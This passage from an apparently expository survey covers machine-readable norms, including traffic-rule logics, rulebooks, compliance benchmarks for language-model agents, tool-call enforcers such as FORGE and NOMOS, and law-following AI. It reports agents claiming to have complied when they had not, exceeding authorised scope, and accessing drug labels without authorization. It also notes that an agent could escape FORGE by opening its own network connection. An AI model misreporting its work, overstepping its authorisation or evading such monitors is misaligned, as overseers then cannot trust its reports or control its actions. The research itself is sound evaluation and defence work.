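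*Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023) describes a method for encoding traffic rules. The encoder first breaks a rule into *atoms*, short statements that are either true or false in a given situation. One atom from Rule 141 is `driver_OvertakeToTheLeftOf_vehicle`. The encoder then identifies the rule's conditions, decides whether it expresses an obligation, prohibition or permission, and writes it in defeasible deontic logic.

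Rule 141 generally forbids drivers to overtake on the left, but one exception applies when the vehicle ahead is turning right. In simplified form:

```
q1   (always)                           ⇒  must not overtake on the left
q2   aheadTurningRight, safeToOvertake  ⇝  may overtake on the left
```

If the state adds another exception, the encoder can write a new defeater and leave q1 unchanged.

It is much harder to decide when `safeToOvertake` is true. Bhuiyan, Governatori and colleagues (2022) list several vague expressions in the overtaking rules, including "clear view" and "approaching traffic", and consider them almost impossible for a vehicle to follow without further interpretation. Someone might define a clear view as a fixed number of metres of visible road. If the number is too high, the car will stay behind a tractor for miles, and if it is too low, the car may overtake when it is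 unsafe. A fixed number also doesn't account for the weather, the speed of the vehicles or the shape of the road, all of which a court can consider.

The group's framework identifies which rules and expressions need such interpretation, then checks a vehicle's behaviour against the encoded rules. *Traffic rules compliance checking of automated vehicle maneuvers* (2024) reports 40 experiments on eight realistic traffic scenarios and calls the framework promising. A traffic code has to cover far more than eight scenarios, so the experiments show only that the encoding works in selected cases.

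British traffic rules raise similar problems. *Mind the Gaps* (2025) translates the Highway Code's rules on junctions into Logical English, a restricted form of English that both people and computers can read. Drivers and machines could then share one version of the rules. But Rule 171 tells drivers to wait for "a safe gap in the traffic", which also has to be defined for a vehicle. The code also mixes legal duties, marked by "MUST" or "MUST NOT", with other rules that mostly describe how a good driver behaves. The encoding therefore has to record which rules are legal duties, so that a car does not treat breaking the law and ignoring advice as equally serious.

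*Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (2022) separates the rules from the vehicle's decision-making, much as a policy decision point is separate from the device it controls. This lets different vehicles use the same encoded rules.

The law provides no exception for some situations. *An ontology-based approach to relax traffic regulation for autonomous vehicle assistance* (2012) describes a car stuck behind an obstacle, with a solid line on one side and a pavement on the other. After a while, a human driver might check that the opposite lane is empty and illegally cross the line. The paper proposes giving autonomous vehicles enough reasoning ability to do the same. In defeasible deontic logic, the prohibition still stands because no exception defeats it. The designer can either add an exception that is not in the law or find a way to choose the least serious violation.

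### Rulebooks

In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) at the self-driving car company nuTonomy assume that a car will sometimes have to violate rules. They define each rule as a function that measures how badly a possible outcome violates it, with 0 for full compliance. An outcome includes the movements of everyone on the road.

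If a rule records only whether a car exceeds the speed limit, a car that has to speed gains nothing by speeding less. Censi and colleagues therefore measure how long the car speeds, or multiply that time by its greatest excess over the limit. For collisions with people, they suggest measuring the energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that cannot avoid a crash still brakes.

A *rulebook* is a set of such rules, some of which rank above others. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, there is a higher-ranked rule that x violates less. For example, a car that meets an obstacle might have four possible paths, where 1 marks a violation:

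| Path | Blocked by the obstacle | Crosses the lane boundary | Too close to the obstacle | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | Shortest |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | Second shortest |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 | Second longest |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0 | Longest |

Suppose the rule against being blocked ranks highest and the rule favouring short paths ranks lowest, with the rules on keeping a safe distance and staying in the lane between them. Path A is then the worst, and C is better than D because it is shorter. If keeping a safe distance ranks above staying in the lane, the car takes C and crosses the boundary, and if the ranking is reversed, it takes B and squeezes past. If neither of these two rules ranks above the other, the rulebook gives no order between B and C, and the manufacturer may choose either.

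Censi and colleagues ran this example through the planning software of a Renault Zoe, and the planned path changed with the ranking as expected. They also simulated an unavoidable collision. The car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second when two vehicles appeared about 12 metres ahead and moved slowly towards it, one in its own lane and one in the opposite lane. With all collisions ranked equally, the car swerved into the opposite lane because the longer path gave it more room to brake. When avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault ranked above avoiding those caused by others, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle driving against the traffic.

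The second ranking therefore made the car accept a faster crash to avoid blame. Censi and colleagues argue that national or global regulations, rather than engineers, should set such priorities after public debate, particularly those on safety and liability.

A rulebook can start with rules that many countries share and then add local ones. Censi and colleagues prove that three changes never reverse an existing preference: ranking two unranked rules, combining rules of equal rank, and adding a new rule at the bottom. This guarantee is of limited help to a regulator that wants to add a safety rule, because such a rule would belong near the top and could change many existing decisions.

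At the time of the paper, nuTonomy's production software used about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that fully covering the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals, in about a dozen priority groups. The experiments test only a few rules at a time, so they do not show whether people could predict the effects of 200.

Strict ranking has another drawback. If keeping distance from the obstacle ranks above staying in the lane, a car that is closer to the obstacle than recommended will cross the lane boundary to gain a single centimetre of clearance. A designer can instead give the two rules equal rank and combine them into a weighted sum, but then has to choose the weights.

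A rulebook also has no separate concept of permission, so a car that makes a safe right turn at a red light counts as violating the red-light rule unless the rule's violation measure includes the exception. Censi and colleagues mention deontic logic as one way to define a rule. Defeasible deontic logic could determine whether a manoeuvre violates a traffic rule, and the rulebook could then rank the manoeuvres that do.

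### Weighted violations and mistaken beliefs

*A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (Engesser and Ciabattoni, 2026) gives each norm a weight and has the agent choose the decision with the lowest total weight of violations. In this doxastic (belief-related) logic, a norm can depend on what agents believe about the facts and about other norms.

Suppose a car is stuck behind a parked van. Crossing the solid line has a weight of 2, blocking traffic 5, and endangering a cyclist 100. The car's sensors show an empty lane, so it crosses the line (weight 2) instead of waiting (weight 5). But a cyclist is hidden behind the van, so crossing actually has a total weight of 102. Engesser and Ciabattoni call the car's choice optimal *subjectively*, relative to its beliefs, but not *objectively*, relative to the facts.

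They identify conditions under which the subjective and objective answers are the same, and others under which a program can quickly convert the decision into weighted partial MaxSAT, a standard problem in which some constraints are compulsory and the rest carry weights. Existing software can then search for the best choice. Because the weights are added, an agent might commit a serious violation to avoid many minor ones, which a strictly ranked rulebook would not allow.

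## Written policies for language-model agents

A language-model agent can take its rules in ordinary English, whereas Bhuiyan and colleagues had to break each Queensland traffic rule into atoms before a program could apply it. A *language model* is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. It becomes an agent when other software carries out its *tool calls*, which are structured requests such as `cancel_reservation` with a booking number. Developers usually write the policy as a document and place it in the model's input or in a file that the model can open.

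The hospital could give such a robot the sentence "Enter a ward only with a nurse's approval" unchanged. Nobody would have to define "ward" or choose between ∃ and ∀, and the model could probably handle cases that nobody foresaw, such as a nurse who approves by text message. But no component would check the proposed entry against a rule and decide whether it is allowed. The policy is only one of many influences on the model's output, so the robot might ask for approval one day and enter without it the next. A reasoner can prove that a KAoS policy covers an action, but measuring how well a language model follows a written policy requires running the model many times and counting the violations.

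### Measuring compliance

τ-bench, from 2024, was an early benchmark of this kind. An agent serves a simulated customer of an airline or a shop under a short written policy, and a program compares the final state of the database with the correct one. Its 2025 successor, τ²-bench, adds a telecoms company whose customers must carry out some steps themselves. As *PolicyGuide* (2026) explains, some tasks require the agent to make a change correctly, and others require it to refuse a change that the policy forbids.

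Because an agent's behaviour varies, researchers repeat each task and report pass^k, the probability that all k trials of a task succeed. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) ran the airline tasks with Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. On average, the agents succeeded in 74.7% of single trials, but they succeeded in all four trials on only 58.0% of tasks. The failures were concentrated in particular tasks, since if every task had been equally difficult, the agents would have succeeded in all four trials on only about 31% of them.

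These scores do not measure compliance directly, because an agent can follow the policy and still book the wrong flight, or break it and still leave the database in the correct state. According to *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), the tasks where outcome scores and behaviour scores diverge are those that call for a refusal. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) tested an agent that used a fairly small open model, and it broke the policy at least once in 52 of its 239 successful retail runs. Most of these violations involved a second change to the customer's records after the customer had said "yes" only once.

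Whether that breaks the policy depends on how one reads it. If every change needs its own confirmation, 66.3% of the agent's changes in the airline tasks were violations, but if one "yes" covers everything the agent has announced, 36.8% were. The director's approval in the grade policy was ambiguous in the same way.

Yu and colleagues also asked another language model to judge 160 of the changes, and its judgments matched those of their checking program only about half the time. They traced 30 of the 77 disagreements to factual mistakes by the model. In four of these cases, it judged that a booking made 23 hours earlier fell outside a 24-hour cancellation window. Another 43 disagreements came from different readings of the confirmation rule. A published compliance rate therefore depends partly on who or what judges compliance.

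The policies in τ²-bench are a few pages long, and every task in a domain shares the same one. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on handbooks of 20 to 124 pages. Experts wrote the handbooks for ten fictional companies. Each of the 65 tasks changes some of the rules, such as who may authorise a dismissal, so an agent cannot rely on a version it has seen before.

In one task, the agent has to schedule exit interviews for three employees at a university. It must combine a 41-page handbook with emails in which its author amends the procedure, and find free times in a calendar that already contains 283 events. A program then checks that the calendar has exactly 286 events and that the agent has not sent or deleted any email.

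Panavas and colleagues tested thirty model configurations in July 2026. The best, which used Claude Fable 5, passed 36.2% of trials, and most of the leading models passed fewer than 25%. The grading is strict, because a trial fails if the agent misses any one of about 13 criteria. An agent that met each of 13 independent criteria 92% of the time would meet them all in about a third of trials. When Panavas and colleagues allowed one missed criterion, the best scores roughly doubled. The agents therefore did most of each job correctly, but the missed criterion could be a serious one, such as the ban on dismissing someone without authority.

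The same mistakes recurred across models. Agents obeyed plausible emails from people whom the handbook did not authorise to make the request. They carried out a required check and then acted against its result, or lost details of a rule during a long task. They also claimed to have complied when they had not, so an employer cannot rely on an agent's own reports to monitor it. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, OpenAI dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after tests showed, among other problems, that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

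A language-model agent may also respond differently to two wordings of the same policy, whereas a reasoner always draws the same conclusions from logically equivalent OWL definitions. *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (2026) describes an experiment that gives programming agents one requirement in four styles: as a direct instruction, with reasons, as a conditional and as a prohibition. The agent must put the comment `# @tracked` directly below the first line of every Python function it adds or changes. This requirement has no practical purpose, but a program can check compliance without interpreting anything.

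### Checking each tool call

A developer can keep the written policy and add a separate program that checks each tool call before it runs. This setup resembles the guards and enforcers in KAoS and the normative supervisor for Pac-Man. *AgentSpec* (2025) presents an early rule language for such checks, in which each rule has a trigger, conditions and a response. For example, when an agent starts a payment above a certain amount, the system asks the user to confirm it.

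Palumbo and colleagues built a system called FORGE, whose rules are in Datalog, a relative of Prolog. Unlike Rei's Prolog programs, a Datalog program always finishes on a finite set of facts. In simplified notation, one of the airline rules is:

```
Deny(call)  if  tool(call) = book_reservation
            and bags(call) > 0
            and not customerAskedForBags
```

The rule blocks a booking that includes bags unless the system has a record that the customer asked for them. Its last line uses negation as failure, so the rule treats a missing record as no request. FORGE obtains the record by interpreting what the customer wrote, and a misreading would make the rule give the wrong result.

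Some rules depend on earlier events, so FORGE keeps a graph of messages, tool calls and results, with a link wherever one could have influenced another. Palumbo and colleagues tested this on MALADE, a system in which several agents look for evidence that a type of drug affects a health outcome. In that test, an agent may read drug labels from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) only if a supervisor has approved and the user it works for has the right role.

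1. An agent tries to query the FDA's database, and FORGE holds the call.
2. FORGE collects facts about the call, the user and the earlier events in the graph that could have influenced the call.
3. The Datalog engine works out what follows. A `Deny` always blocks the call, and an `Allow` without a `Deny` releases it. If neither follows, a default applies.
4. The graph contains no approval for this agent's current session, so FORGE refuses the call and tells the agent why.
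5. The agent requests approval through another tool, receives it and tries again.

Each approval applies only to the session in which the agent obtained it. The Rei and Ponder versions of the grade policy had no such limit.

Palumbo and colleagues ran the system on three medical questions, five times each, with and without FORGE.

| | Without FORGE | With FORGE |
|---|---|---|
| Trials that complied with the policy | 0 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
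| Correct answers | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Average time | 59.4 seconds | 67.3 seconds |
| Average cost | $0.059 | $0.071 |

Without FORGE, the agents accessed the labels 40 times without authorization. Perfect compliance with FORGE is unsurprising, because blocked calls cannot succeed. The agents also answered every question correctly despite the refusals, which is more informative. Most of the extra time and money went on refused calls and second attempts.

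On τ²-bench, FORGE raised average success from 74.7% to 81.5% in the airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% in the retail tasks, but Gemini's success in the airline tasks fell from 82.5% to 81.0%. The average airline trial time rose from 67.1 to 70.7 seconds, while retail times hardly changed. Checking one call typically took less than a millisecond.

Enforcing rules can help an agent succeed. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) attributes this effect to preventing violations that silently corrupt the database and leave the agent unable to complete the task. If a check blocks the forbidden change, the agent can try something else. In Palumbo and colleagues' results, the gains came from tasks in which FORGE had blocked at least one action. For those tasks, the airline success rate was 31.1 percentage points higher than without FORGE. This benefit depends on the benchmark, which counts many violations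 as failures. Where breaking a rule is the quickest way to finish a job, enforcing the rule will make the job slower or impossible.

FORGE guarantees compliance only if it intercepts every relevant action and receives accurate facts about each one. An agent that opened its own network connection, outside the software that FORGE monitors, would escape control. The rules must also match what the organisation intended. Yu and colleagues note that their own system governs tool calls but not conversation, so it could not stop an agent from telling a customer something confidential.

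Some developers use a second language model as the checker. In *PolicyGuard*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) argue that compliance often depends on the whole conversation, for example on whether the customer really agreed to a change. Their checker reads the conversation and the policy, and suggests a remedy when something is wrong. It raised the share of the airline tasks that succeeded in all four trials by 12 percentage points with each of GPT 5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and by 6 with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

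Yu and colleagues built their own model-based checker and compared it with fixed rules. Task success did not differ significantly, but conversations took 74% longer with the checker. When a smaller local model served as the checker, the agent succeeded in all five trials on 16% of tasks, compared with 32% under the fixed rules. A model-based checker can interpret situations that a fixed rule cannot, but someone also has to measure how often the checker is right.

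### Turning prose into rules

Writing rules by hand takes time and expertise, so several groups have used language models to translate policies into rules. A translation error can affect every later decision, but people have time to check the translation before the agent starts work.

Yu and colleagues' system, NOMOS, gives a language model each clause of a policy and a list of conditions that people have already defined. The model chooses a condition and the tools it should apply to. NOMOS repeats this five times. An ordinary program checks whether each proposed rule could work, and it repaired or rejected 29 of 79 proposals for the airline and 7 of 53 for the shop. NOMOS then keeps the rules that most of the runs agree on.

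| Fault | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Applies to every tool instead of particular ones | 11 | 2 |
| Needs information that the tool does not receive | 8 | 1 |
| Requires something that no available tool can provide | 5 | 0 |
| Demands the customer's confirmation just to look something up | 5 | 0 |
| Blocks the tool needed to satisfy the rule | 0 | 4 |

The last fault came from a clause requiring agents to authenticate the customer at the start of the conversation. The model turned it into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two tools that perform it, so no conversation could have progressed. A human employee would see the implied exception. In a separate test without the checks, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not function. A larger commercial model also made some of these mistakes.

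A rule can pass all these checks and still misstate the policy. One telecoms policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the translated rule forbade payment requests for overdue bills. Yu and colleagues caught the error by applying the rule to recorded conversations, where it would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests made in successful runs.

Another mistake was harder to find because the rules that Yu and colleagues had written by hand for comparison contained it too. The airline does not let customers change basic economy flights, but it does let them upgrade the cabin on those flights. One tool handles both requests, and the translated rule blocked both.

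With the checked rules in force, the share of changes that violated the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the shop. Part of the airline result reflects the agent making fewer changes, 116 instead of 353. Task success did not fall significantly in either domain. The figures cover only the clauses Yu and colleagues encoded for measurement, 16 for the airline and 11 for the shop. NOMOS extracted rules from only 6 of the airline policy's 8 sections and 8 of the shop policy's 12. The work is a preprint from a company testing its own system.

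A more basic task is to recognise whether a sentence states an obligation, a permission or a prohibition. Kaewsawee gave a small language model 443 rules from institutional policies, and it classified 86.9% correctly. A simple statistical classifier that counted words scored 90.3%, although it had the advantage of learning from labelled examples in the same collection. The language model did worst on permissions, labelling 22 of 75 as obligations. An agent that treated a permission as an obligation would always take an action that was only optional. Permissions are difficult to recognise because "may" can also express a possibility, as in "fees may change".

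*Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives examples of errors that are easy to miss. In January 2024, its authors asked a language model to translate short legal statements into program code. The model invented a function for checking licences, which caused an obvious failure. Other translations ran normally and looked plausible but were wrong, including a check that was always true. The authors accepted these at first and found the errors only while preparing the paper. The model also left out time limits unless they asked for them. Newer models should make fewer such mistakes, but the remaining ones would be just as hard to notice because they would still produce no warning.

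Translations can also change from one run to the next. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) reports that results varied even when the researchers fixed the settings meant to make the model's output repeatable. The researchers judged each translation on six points, including whether it covers the whole passage, has the right conditions and uses the same name for the same thing throughout.

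Palumbo and colleagues recommend checking translations in both directions. Every requirement in the original should have at least one rule, and every rule should have a basis in the original. The first check would have caught the health and safety clause missing from the Rei+ version of XPhone's policy. The second might catch the reversed payment rule, but only if the reviewer reads it carefully enough to notice the reversal.

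### Law-following AI

A company's written policy may require an agent to do something illegal. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose that developers design agents to obey the law. They expect future agents to perform computer-based tasks as competently as human experts, including tasks that would be crimes if a person did them. In a shorter article, *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (2025), O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan argue that before giving agents public power, governments should verify that they will obey the law even when instructed not to. Human officials can refuse illegal orders, and replacing them with agents that carry out every instruction would remove that safeguard.

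The proposal raises the question of how a law can apply to software, since legal duties normally fall on people and on organisations that the law treats as persons. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that an agent could be a *legal actor*, with duties but without the full rights of a person. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) compares this idea with existing legal forms, including one in Spain, and examines whether law-following agents are technically feasible.

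The benchmark results give technical grounds for doubt. The best agent in July 2026 failed nearly two-thirds of trials that involved a single handbook, and a country's law is far longer, changes often and depends on court decisions. Checks on tool calls could enforce some clear legal prohibitions, but they would be less useful for standards that require someone to judge the circumstances, such as "a safe gap in the traffic" or consent that is "freely given". The results count against relying on such an agent with public power soon, but they do not undermine the goal itself, because an agent that obeys most laws is better than one that ignores them all.

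Another objection is that nobody wants an agent to follow every law. *Law-Following AI 1*, an earlier statement of the idea on an internet forum, accepts this and refers to "some defined set of human-originating rules", which someone has to choose. A critic in the discussion argued that choosing a set would achieve little, because an agent that followed human preferences would obey any obviously good law anyway. That argument assumes that developers can already make agents follow human preferences reliably. The reply was that most people would rather live among agents that scrupulously followed the law than among agents that ignored it and simply pursued their objectives.

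Strict obedience can also produce bad results. The driverless taxi with a sick passenger would have to keep to the speed limit unless the law excused it, and it would have to judge whether the excuse applied. An agent might also obey the law while lobbying people to change it to suit its goals. Ponder's meta-policy against letting managers retract the policies that bind them addresses a similar danger, but a ban on lobbying would be much harder to define.

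More than forty scholars of law, computer science and related subjects discussed such problems at a workshop in August 2025. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) summarise the discussions in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, but warn that individual participants may disagree with many of the ideas. In the original article, O'Keefe and colleagues call their account "only a first step".
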